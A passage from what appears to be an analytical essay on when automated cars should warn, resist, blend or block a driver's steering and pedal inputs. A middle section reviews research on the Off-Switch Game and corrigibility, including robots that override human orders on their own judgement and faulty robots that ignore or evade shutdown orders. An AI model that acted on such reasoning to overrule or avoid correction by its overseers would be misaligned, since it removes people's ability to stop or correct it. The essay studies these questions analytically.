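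Twelve people tested the program on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. With the program's help, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though the program was changing their actions.

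A car could use the same idea when a driver takes over at an unfamiliar speed. In a simple model of steering, a wheel angle that accelerates the car sideways at 1.5 m/s² at 60 km/h produces 6 m/s² at 120 km/h. If the machine inferred that the driver was still steering for 60 km/h, it could turn the road wheels a quarter as far and deliver the gentle lane change the driver wanted. But a driver dodging a tyre might want 6 m/s² and would turn the wheel by the same amount. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to infer a person's goals and mistaken beliefs at the same time, so their program starts with known goals. A car could perhaps learn from ordinary lane changes, once it had seen where each one ended.

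Their method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, but the drivers in Russell's steering experiments were relearning the controls from one lane change to the next. The estimate would therefore be least reliable in the first seconds after a handoff. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues fitted models of the controls with at most seven adjustable numbers, which is few for a car on a wet road in traffic.

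### Skill and the machine's trust in the driver

The machine can judge skill by comparing what the driver does with what a competent driver would do. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that calculate steering from the path a driver wants to follow and the current state of the car. Corrections much later or larger than such a model predicts suggest poor control. They might also mean that the machine has guessed the wrong path, so an estimate of skill depends on an estimate of intention.

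Most research on trust in automation is about how far people trust machines. A driver who trusts the car too much may stop watching the road. But the car's decision to refuse an input depends on how far it trusts the driver. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, cited in *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021), have worked on estimating drivers' trust in automation in real time and on a two-way model of trust between humans and robots. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) also propose tracking the human's trust and the robot's trust together, so that the robot can act on both, though their proposal is for robots in general. Wang and colleagues still list how to evaluate trust between driver and automation while the car is moving among the field's basic research questions.

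For a machine, "trust" can simply mean the probability that this driver will manage this manoeuvre. Suppose the car has watched the driver complete 20 calm lane changes out of 20. A standard rule for estimating a success rate from a short record, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) = 21/22

or about 95% for the next calm lane change. The car has never watched this driver make an emergency swerve, so for that the rule gives 1/2, which just expresses ignorance. It would be a mistake to carry the 95% over from one manoeuvre to the other. Data from other drivers would give a better starting point than 1/2, but those drivers may be more or less skilled than this one.

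A score of 50% also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A driver who had failed 100 of 200 swerves would get the same score as one with no record. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies set-based estimation to drivers of conditionally automated cars. Set-based methods generally produce the whole range of states that fit the measurements. The range would be wide for the driver with no record, and the machine could treat that as a reason to be cautious about its own judgement.

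### Combining the pedal and the eyes

Suppose a driver floors the accelerator towards a near obstacle. This could be pedal misapplication, meaning that the driver meant to brake, or the driver could have a reason to accelerate, such as a plan to steer round the obstacle and join faster traffic. Bayes' rule lets the machine combine what it knows:

odds of error after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

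A likelihood ratio measures how many times more common a signal is when the driver has made an error than when the input is intentional. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Before considering how the driver pressed the pedal, the machine sets the odds that the press was a mistake rather than intentional at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. The pedal went down abruptly and all the way, which is 30 times more likely if the press was a mistake. This raises the odds to 30 to 20, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The camera shows that the driver's eyes were off the road, which is 4 times more likely if the press was a mistake. This raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

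The result is sensitive to the starting odds. If only one such input in 201 were an error (odds of 1 to 200), the same two signals would give about a 38% probability of error. Errors might well be more common in a car park than on a motorway slip road, so a single starting figure for all driving would be wrong much of the time.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent, both among drivers who made an error and among those who did not. Drivers who press the wrong pedal would have to show the abrupt pedal pattern equally often whether they were looking away or ahead, and the same would have to hold for drivers who accelerate on purpose. This is doubtful because someone who looks up from a phone in alarm may stamp on a pedal as a result, in which case the gaze and pedal signals partly reflect the same event.

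If so, looking away multiplies the odds of error by less than 4. Suppose that among drivers with the abrupt pedal pattern, looking away is only 1.5 times as likely when the driver is making an error. The odds of error then rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and the probability to 69%. A machine that multiplied the odds by 4 would calculate 86%.

Adding more signals can make this worse. Head direction comes from the same camera as eye direction and nearly always agrees with it. If the machine counted head direction as another independent factor of 4, its estimated probability of a pedal error would rise to 96%, even though the signal adds almost no new information. Engineers can avoid this by estimating how often the signals occur together, but that takes many recordings of real pedal errors. Whether 69% or 86% would justify cutting the power depends on the harm from cutting it wrongly and the harm from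 failing to cut it when the driver has made an error.

### When the estimate misleads

Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether a driver's input is right. An attentive driver can misjudge the speed of a car in the mirror, or watch the wreck ahead so closely that he fails to check the next lane, as many of Gold's drivers did. An inattentive driver can also do the right thing. He may brake because a passenger shouts or because he glimpses movement at the edge of his vision, before the camera registers that his eyes have returned to the road. If the machine discounted every input that followed a glance away, it would reject some inputs from drivers who had just noticed a hazard.

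Emergencies are also rare in the data that driver models learn from. Under the statistical rule of three, a system that makes no mistakes in n trials could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3/n. To show that a model misreads fewer than 1% of emergency inputs, engineers would need about 300 emergencies without a misreading, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. Simulators can supply that many emergencies, but real fear may change how people press a pedal or grip a wheel.

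Accuracy may also differ between groups of drivers. A camera may read the eyelids less well behind sunglasses or thick lenses, or on faces unlike those in its training data. Someone with arthritis may grip the wheel lightly, and a driver with a tremor may make steering corrections that look like poor control. An overall average can hide these differences. If a classifier is right 98% of the time for nine drivers in ten and 80% of the time for the tenth, its overall accuracy is still 96%. Studies with ten or twelve participants, like those of Driggs-Campbell and Reddy, are far too small to detect such gaps.

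In the pedal example, suppose the camera often misreads the eyes of drivers in one group, so that for them a reading of "eyes off the road" is only twice as likely when they have made an error as when they haven't. The correct probability of error would be 75%, but a machine that used the general figure of 4 would calculate 86%. It would mistakenly refuse those drivers more often than others, even though they drove no differently.

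### Drivers who learn to satisfy the monitor

A monitor that repeatedly warns drivers also trains them to do whatever stops the warnings. One man told Perry and Ammari that he rested his elbow on the armrest to keep pressure on the wheel. This was a comfortable way to apply the force his car required, and he wasn't necessarily trying to cheat.

The same can happen with gaze. Suppose attentive drivers face the road 95% of the time and inattentive ones 50%. An attentive driver is then 1.9 times as likely to be facing the road, so facing the road is modest but useful evidence of attention. If an alarm sounds whenever drivers look away, the inattentive ones may learn to face forwards 90% of the time while thinking about something else. The ratio then falls to about 1.06, and facing the road is almost no evidence of attention. A designer who kept using the old ratio would trust these drivers more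 than before, even though they were no more attentive.

The alarm may still do some good, because a driver who faces the road will see more of it than one who is reading. The trouble comes when the car also uses that signal to decide whether to trust the driver's steering, because drivers can learn to hold their heads still. Designers could base that decision on signals that are harder to produce without paying attention, such as whether the driver's eyes follow a merging car. This test needs other traffic, though, and on an empty road at night the car may have little to judge by except the driver's eyelids and grip. If a carmaker designs only for regulators' tests of attentiveness, its drivers could pass them without knowing what is in the next lane.

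## When refusing the driver is the better choice

In the pedal example, the car calculated a probability of either 69% or 86% that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Whether it should cut the power depends on that probability and on how much harm it would do by wrongly cutting the power or wrongly leaving it on.

Let q be the probability that the input is wrong, C the loss from accepting a wrong input, and D the loss from refusing a right one. Accepting the input has an expected loss of qC, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − q)D. Refusal is better when qC is greater than (1 − q)D, which rearranges to

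q > D / (C + D)

If a mistaken refusal and a mistaken acceptance are equally harmful, the machine should refuse when the probability that the driver's input is wrong exceeds 50%. If a mistaken refusal does one fiftieth of the harm of a mistaken acceptance, that threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. If it does fifty times the harm, the threshold rises to about 98%.

Equivalently, the machine should refuse when the odds of an error exceed D/C. In the pedal example, the odds were 2.25 to 1 if the machine allowed for the overlap between its signals and 6 to 1 if it ignored the overlap. Ignoring it would therefore change the decision only if a mistaken refusal did between 2.25 and 6 times as much harm as a mistaken acceptance. In a car park, wrongly cutting the power usually delays the driver by a few seconds, while accepting the wrong pedal could kill someone, so the car should cut the power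 on either figure. On a level crossing with a train coming, however, losing power could be fatal.

C and D measure the extra harm compared with the correct choice. Suppose the collision in case A of the motorway example would do 100 units of harm. If the machine blocks the turn and the car then hits the hazard that prompted the takeover request, doing 60 units of harm, the refusal prevents only 40. C is therefore 40 instead of 100, and refusing the driver requires more certainty.

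### Braking and blocked steering

If a machine wrongly blocks a swerve, the car may hit whatever the driver was trying to avoid, whereas unnecessary braking only slows the car a little and the driver can still steer. Suppose that hitting the debris in case B would do 60 units of harm and braking unnecessarily would do 2. With C at 100, the probability of driver error above which the machine should intervene is 37.5% for blocking the steering and about 2% for braking. If the machine estimates that probability at 10%, it should brake but leave the steering alone.

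This overstates the case for braking if braking would prevent only part of the harm. If it would prevent half, C for braking is 50 and the threshold is nearly 4%, still far below the threshold for blocking the steering.

Braking can also cause a crash. If a car at 120 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, it loses about 11 km/h, and a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time gets only about 3 metres closer before responding. But if the front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the following driver needs a gap of 50 metres to avoid a collision, even if they then brake equally hard. Many motorway drivers follow more closely than that. If unnecessary hard braking had a 20% chance of causing a rear-end collision that did 50 units of harm, D would rise from 2 to 12 and the threshold to about 11%. A car with rear sensors could calculate the threshold for each situation.

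Hard braking can also spoil a good swerve, because both use the same tyre grip. With the grip assumed earlier, a driver swerving at 8 m/s² leaves only about 5 m/s² for braking, and the car would slide if the machine braked harder than that.

When the machine has more than two options, it can compare the expected loss of each. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the probability that the driver was dodging something rose to 90% after a sharp left turn. Suppose hitting the object does 60 units of harm at full speed and 20 after hard braking, unnecessary hard braking does 5, and hitting a car in the left lane does 100.

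| What the machine does | Expected loss if the left lane is 95% likely to be occupied | Expected loss if the left lane is 2% likely to be occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the steering | 95 | 2 |
| Holds the lane at the same speed | 54 | 54 |
| Holds the lane and brakes hard | 18.5 | 18.5 |

The machine should obey the driver's swerve when the left lane is probably empty. If the lane is probably occupied, the machine should refuse the swerve but treat it as a reason to brake, since the driver has probably seen something.

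### The Off-Switch Game

A machine that compares losses like this will sometimes overrule a person. AI researchers have studied the related question of whether a machine built to serve a person would let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot doesn't know U, the value of its plan to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

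Neth (2025) illustrates the game in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

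The robot does better by asking Alice first because she rejects only the bookings that would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better when the plan could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5.

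People also make mistakes. Suppose the robot's plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.2. A person who errs with probability e will allow a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

Deferring to the person is better than acting alone only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's plan, which here means e must be below 0.4. If the robot's plans were good 95% of the time, it would gain from deferring only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time.

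Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the plan, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the plan's value, and E is the average over the robot's belief. A correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices reflect what the plan is worth. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped these assumptions about the robot's belief and the person's errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

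Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the first term is small. The car's objective is clear, to drive safely to the school, and the child's choices give almost no information about whether it is doing so. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, since it would then defer more but be less useful.

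### How vetoing a plan differs from steering a car

In the Off-Switch Game, the machine proposes an action and the person can veto it. During an emergency handoff, the driver gives the command and the machine may be able to veto it. A driver who swerves rejects the machine's plan to stay in the lane and also chooses a particular manoeuvre to replace it. A driver who swerves to avoid a tyre can be right to reject the plan but wrong about the manoeuvre if the next lane is occupied.

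The game also gives the person a safe choice, since switching the robot off is worth zero, but a car at 120 km/h has no such choice. In the example with the 0.6 probability, suppose that each rejection is worth −0.5 on average because the replacement manoeuvre is risky. Deferring is then worth 0.4 − 1.1e, which is better than acting alone only if the person errs less than about 18% of the time, down from 40%.

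The original game is about what the person wants, but the driver and the car in cases A and B both want to avoid a crash. They disagree because each has detected something the other has missed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cover this. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

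| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because running old code on the wrong computer does little damage. So even with a perfectly rational person, the best assistant sometimes acts without permission.

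Garber and colleagues also proved that one party can make the decision alone if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can pass on all its observations. Neither condition holds in the motorway case with both a tyre and a second car. The driver can't describe a tyre to the machine in half a second. The machine might manage to warn the driver about the other car, but Garber and colleagues found that giving the human better information can make the best-performing AI defer less often. We therefore shouldn't expect a warning system to reduce the number of refusals, even if it prevents crashes.

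### The gain from disobeying an imperfect person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders instead of vetoes, which is closer to driving. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how fast or how smooth it is. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the worse a mistake is, the less often she makes it.

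Milli and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates, from all the orders so far, how much weight the person gives each feature of an action, and then chooses the action that scores best. They proved that, with a correct model, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better whenever the person is imperfect, because a single order may be a slip, but many orders together reveal what she wants. In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the gain from disobeying took longer to appear with a more erratic person, because erratic orders are weaker evidence, but it eventually became larger.

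The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model contained irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient one.

The mathematics also shows how a model can rule out a correct order in advance. If no set of weights in the model would make an action the best one, the robot will never carry it out, however often the person orders it. Case B has the same problem, except that the model lacks an object on the road rather than a preference. If the model contains only a clear lane and a driver who wants to stay safe, the car has no reason to swerve suddenly.

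As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain them. If the model often couldn't explain the orders, the robot stayed obedient. This recovered much of the lost value in their simulations. A car could run the same check during ordinary driving, but it would learn little about emergencies. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better. In their driving examples, a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

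### When the machine itself is faulty

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that these results depend on the robot's software being correct, whereas people need an off switch most when it isn't. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a person's goals by working with them. In Carey's example, a programmer has made a sign error in 10% of robots. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. In the bad half, the faulty robots calculate that the risky action is worth +54, so they take it whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the robots can gain in all the other cases.

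If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shutdown. The working robots earn 1 and the faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can find a way to avoid receiving the order. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove or bypass it.

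He also found a flaw in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one and always carries out the bad one. While the robot obeys, it will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it will pass the trial and then carry out the bad action indefinitely.

A driver's means of overruling a car shouldn't depend on the same sensors and software that may have caused the mistake. Pilots of the 737 MAX could stop MCAS only after working out what was wrong. But Carey's hard-coded order leads to a harmless state, while a turn of the steering wheel may not. A module that always followed the wheel would let the driver correct every sensor fault they noticed, but it would also steer into the other car in case A.

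Later authors have weakened the original result further. Neth points out that a machine may not benefit from asking if it might misread the answer. In the hotel example where asking is worth 40.5 and booking 40, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41m if Rob misreads either answer with probability m. This is less than 40 once m exceeds about 1.2%. Cars already misread flinches as requests for control, probably more often than that. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome may sensibly refuse to gather information, because the information might mislead it.

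*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain about what they want and regards them as irrational. A car that mistakes a competent driver for a panicking one would have the same problem. More observation might not correct the mistake, since according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), some actions suit two goals so well that a machine can never be certain from them which goal a person has. For example, moving left is the natural way to begin both an overtake and an escape.

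*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of goals meant to guarantee that it accepts correction. One penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. This goal allows a brief touch of the brakes, because the driver can still swerve a moment later. It gives less guidance 25 metres from an obstacle, where obeying the driver and refusing can both be irreversible.

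### Reasons to obey when refusal looks better

Even if refusal has the lower expected loss, there may be moral reasons to let the driver decide, such as consent. A driver alone on an empty road has a claim to take risks with his own safety, like the patient in Critch and Krueger's example who may refuse an anaesthetic. The claim is weaker with an adult passenger in the car and much weaker with a small child. Drivers might also consent to being overruled, for instance by choosing the feature when they buy the car, as a surgical patient agrees in advance to let others decide while he is unconscious. Someone who borrows or rents the car has not chosen the feature.

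Responsibility is another reason to give the driver the final say. A driver who swerves can explain what he saw and why he acted. If the car blocks him, the decision belongs to engineers who made it years earlier, without knowing anything about this road. However the law assigns blame, this argument supports giving the driver the final say only while he has to answer for the result. It would be much weaker if the manufacturer openly accepted responsibility for refusals.

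The possibility of a fault in the machine matters even if the manufacturer accepts responsibility. Suppose the machine puts the probability that a swerve is wrong at 60%, but there is a 30% chance that its data are bad, and that when they are bad the driver is wrong only 5% of the time. The true figure is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%

With a threshold of 50%, the machine would block the steering if it ignored its own possible faults, but obey the driver if it allowed for them. With a threshold of 2%, it would brake either way. The need to correct faulty machines is therefore a strong argument against blocking the steering but a weak one against adding some braking.

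Predictability is another reason for the car to obey its driver. A driver who knows that the wheel always responds can concentrate on the road. If the response depends on a probability that the driver can't see, the car may allow one swerve and block another that feels identical, and emergencies are too rare for anyone to learn the pattern. A simple rule for refusals, such as never steering into a lane where the car has detected another vehicle, would be easier to learn than a calculation based partly on the driver's eyelids and grip.

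People also like to keep control. *EMMI* (Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues, 2022), which describes a German research project on trust in automated cars, cites studies in which users trusted automation more if they could overrule it, even if they never did. It also cites research suggesting that drivers who intervene after losing track of the situation can endanger road safety. The ability to overrule the car may therefore increase drivers' trust while making them less safe. The project planned to offer indirect control, in which users express a wish and the car carries it out. That might work for choosing a lane on a quiet motorway, but it is unlikely to work for swerving around a tyre.

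### People outside the car

The driver's consent doesn't cover the people in the left lane. They accepted the ordinary risks of traffic when they joined the motorway, but not the risk of a driver steering into them when his car had detected them and could have stopped him.

A designer could count harm to outsiders double to protect them, but this wouldn't always favour refusal. If a wrong swerve would injure someone in another car and a wrong refusal would injure the driver equally badly, the double weight lowers the threshold for refusing from 50% to 33%. But drivers also swerve to avoid pedestrians and cyclists. If the sensors have missed a cyclist, the mistaken refusal harms the outsider, and the double weight raises the threshold to 67%.

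Refusing the driver is the better choice when the machine has clearly detected a person in the path of the driver's input and can brake instead. The main reason to let people take risks that a machine rates as unwise is that they consent to them, and the person in the path has not consented. The machine could still be wrong, but this is less likely if it has tracked the other vehicle well for several seconds and more than one kind of sensor confirms the result. If the path looks clear and the machine has merely failed to find a reason for the swerve, it has little basis for overriding the driver's judgement.

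### Drivers who break rules and drivers who intend harm

The decision rule is based on harm, so an illegal input isn't automatically wrong. A driver may cross a solid line to avoid a child, or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. If the machine can detect that the space is empty, obeying adds almost no risk, while blocking the driver could kill someone. A rule against crossing the line should still raise the machine's estimate of the danger, because oncoming traffic may appear there, but the machine shouldn't treat the rule as a ban.

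A driver racing to hospital with an injured passenger is a harder case. His reason may be excellent, but the car can't confirm it, and his speed endangers everyone he passes. If the car accepted such reasons on the driver's word, it would have to accept them from anyone in a hurry. The car could allow some extra speed on a clear road, where few other people are at risk, and still brake for a pedestrian.

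If a driver deliberately steers at people, the Off-Switch Game gives the wrong answer. Its robot tries to maximise the value of the outcome to the human who controls it, and an attacker values the harm. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might assume people won't knowingly cause harm, but that assumption would also fail here. The machine has to count the losses of everyone on the road, including people the driver doesn't care about.

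A car that detects a pedestrian in its path should brake whether the driver is malicious, distracted or pressing the wrong pedal, because C is very large in all three cases and D is usually small. The driver's intention matters more once the car resists. A distracted driver will probably stop pushing, while an attacker will push harder, so a soft limit that yields to enough force will fail against attackers, who are the most important drivers to stop.

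A hard limit would stop the attacker, but it would also let anyone trap a car by standing in front of it. A driver escaping armed robbers may need to move towards a person blocking the road, and a mistaken refusal could kill the driver. Both situations are rare, and the sensors might record much the same thing in each: a person ahead, an alert driver and a foot hard on the accelerator.

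## Ways to resist, limit or refuse an input

Even when a driver is pressing hard on the accelerator with a person ahead, a car can do more than obey or refuse. It can warn the driver, make the pedal push back against the driver's foot, carry out only part of the command, or reduce the command just enough to keep a crash avoidable. It can also block the command altogether, which leaves the driver with no authority.

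A car can also use several of these methods in turn. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a Japanese research system that first helped drivers notice what was happening on the road, then warned them if their behaviour didn't fit the traffic. It acted on its own only if the warning had no effect or the driver had too little time to respond.

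### Warnings

A warning leaves the driver with full authority. The driver hears a tone, sees a light or feels the wheel vibrate, then has to work out what the warning means and act on it. In case A of the motorway example, that may take too long. A sharp swerve can move the car 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, while people driving by hand in Gold's experiment took about 1.2 seconds to respond to a crash in plain view.

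A car can warn the driver earlier only if it has an earlier sign of what the driver is about to do. Inagaki cites software that detected truck drivers' plans to change lanes a couple of seconds ahead, based on how often they checked the side mirror. But the driver in case A looked up from a phone and swerved without checking the mirror, so this software would not have predicted the swerve.

People may also disregard a warning because they interpret it in a reasonable but wrong way (Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?*). For example, just after a takeover request, a driver might mistake a second tone for a repeat of the first and steer even harder.

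### Resistance in the wheel or pedal

A motor can make the steering wheel harder to turn in the dangerous direction. Inagaki calls this soft protection if the driver can still override it and hard protection if not, much like the soft and hard limits in aircraft. In simulator experiments at the University of Tsukuba, the resisting torque rose from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. At the rim of the simulator's 38-centimetre wheel, the force rose from about 5 newtons to 50, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. Most adults can overcome that force, so it works mainly as a warning that drivers feel in their hands.

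In haptic shared control, the machine applies force to the steering wheel all the time, not just in emergencies, and the car follows the wheel as driver and machine turn it together. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and either give way or push back. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, favour this method for as long as drivers remain responsible, because it makes disagreements "tangible and correctable".

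A driver can't tell from feel alone why the wheel is stiff. There could be a car on the left, or the steering could be broken, and the driver may push harder without knowing which.

Resistance in the accelerator might make a careless driver ease off. But a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake expects some resistance, because brake pedals normally push back, and will press harder when the car doesn't slow down. Cutting the engine's power is therefore likely to work better for pedal misapplication than resisting the foot.

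### Blending two commands

The machine can also combine the driver's command with its own. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula:

u_s = λ u_h + (1 − λ) u_c

Here u_h is the driver's command, u_c is the machine's, and u_s is what the car carries out. The driver's share, λ, lies between 0 and 1. Engineers can fix it in advance or let it vary, for instance with the driver's state.

Suppose a car must move at least 2 metres to one side to clear an obstacle straight ahead. The driver steers 2 metres to the left and the machine steers 2 metres to the right. Either command alone would avoid the obstacle, but if the car gives them equal weight, it drives straight into it. If the driver's command has weight λ and the machine's has weight 1 − λ, the car ends up 2 − 4λ metres to the right of its original line. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, that is less than 2 metres to either side, so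 every mixture of the two commands causes a crash.

Blending the driver's command with the machine's is safe only if the commands between them are safe too. The machine could check this first and, if the driver is steering toward a clear side of the obstacle, plan its own path around that side before blending the two commands.

That wouldn't help in case B, because the machine hasn't detected the debris. If the driver steers to move the car 2 metres sideways and the machine steers to keep it in place, the car moves 1 metre when both inputs have equal weight, and one side hits the debris. The driver may notice the weak response and turn the wheel further. If the machine then treats the larger input as a sign of panic and lowers λ, the car will respond even less.

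If the blending happens between the steering wheel and the tyres, the driver may not feel any force from the machine, and the steering will just seem to have changed. The drivers in Russell's study needed several lane changes to adjust to a new steering ratio. With a varying λ, the ratio could change again before a driver had adjusted.

### The smallest correction that restores safety

A car can also leave the driver's command alone until it breaks a safety rule, and then change it as little as possible. One way to write such a rule is with a control barrier function, h, which measures how much room the car has left before a crash becomes unavoidable. It is positive while there is room and zero at the boundary. The rule limits how quickly the room may shrink:

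dh/dt ≥ −k h

The less room the car has, the more slowly it may use up the rest. The constant k sets how strict the rule is. A filter then looks at all the commands that satisfy the rule and picks the one closest to the driver's command, u_d:

minimise (u − u_d)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h

If the driver's own command satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, with maximum braking a, the room left is the distance minus the braking distance:

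h = d − v²/(2a)

The distance shrinks at the rate v, and an acceleration u changes the speed, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the rule and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

Take a = 8 m/s², v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and k = 1 per second. The braking distance is 25 metres. At 45 metres from the obstacle, h is 20 metres and the limit is zero, so the driver may hold this speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres, h is 10 metres and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The filter does nothing if the driver is already braking at 5 m/s², but if the driver's foot is on the accelerator, the car brakes at 4 m/s². At 25 metres, the filter requires full braking.

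A larger k delays the intervention and makes it harsher. With k = 2, the driver could hold 20 m/s until 35 metres from the obstacle, and the required braking would then rise from zero to the maximum within only 10 metres.

The filter also needs the right figure for a, the maximum deceleration the tyres can manage. If that is only 6 m/s², the car must brake at 5.5 m/s² when it is 35 metres away, but a filter still set to 8 m/s² will require only 4 m/s².

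The filter ignores steering, so it may brake when the driver is about to swerve round the obstacle. With the 9.4 m/s² of tyre grip assumed earlier, braking at 4 m/s² still leaves about 8.5 m/s² for steering.

*Driving Assistance for Collision Avoidance by Simultaneous Intervention in Steering and Throttle Operations* (Wu and Wada, 2025) presents a method that controls steering and acceleration together. The method predicts the car's motion over a short period and chooses a steering torque and an acceleration meant to prevent a collision during a lane change while keeping the car in its lane. It makes this choice by solving a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. The barrier filter is also a quadratic program, because it minimises a square.

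The permitted command closest to the driver's may still not achieve what the driver intended. In the motorway case with both a tyre and a second car, the closest permitted steering might take the car only as far as the lane marking, where it would miss the second car but could still hit the tyre. If a lorry were close behind, a rule against hard braking could leave no permitted command, and engineers would have to decide in advance which rule the car should break first.

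### Full blocking and steer-by-wire

With full blocking, the driver's input has no effect, however hard they push. Inagaki's Japanese-language explainer *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (2018) describes two ways to block a lane change. The machine can lock the steering wheel, or it can let the driver turn the wheel while it steers the tyres itself to keep the car in its lane.

In most cars, a steering column links the steering wheel to the tyres. To refuse a turn, the machine has to hold the column still against the driver's force, and any correction it makes at the tyres also moves the steering wheel. Steer-by-wire, the car's equivalent of fly-by-wire, replaces that link with a computer that signals a motor to turn the tyres. A second motor applies force to the steering wheel to simulate the feel of the road. The computer can then ignore the driver's steering without physically resisting it.

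When the machine blocks a lane change, the driver may feel the wheel turn normally while the car goes straight on, which is alarming if nothing explains it. Blocking also prevents the driver from correcting the machine when it is wrong. In Inagaki's example, a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly just ahead, and even full braking would not prevent a collision. If the machine has blocked the lane change, the driver cannot steer away. Full blocking also breaks the guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, described in Inagaki's 2008 paper, under which drivers should be able to override an assistance system while it is acting.

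### Experiments on blocked lane changes

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning sound, a heavier steering wheel and full blocking in a driving simulator, with a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Full blocking prevented more collisions than the heavier wheel, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. An earlier experiment, *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai), found that drivers accepted automatic intervention as long as it couldn't take them by surprise.

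If a system detects every danger in a test, blocking the driver's input will look good. Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions during Lane Change*, added dangers that the system could not detect. In a simulator, 48 drivers had to overtake slower vehicles at 80 km/h. Half had soft protection, with torque rising to 9.6 newton metres, and half had hard protection, in which the system took over the steering while the driver kept control of the speed.

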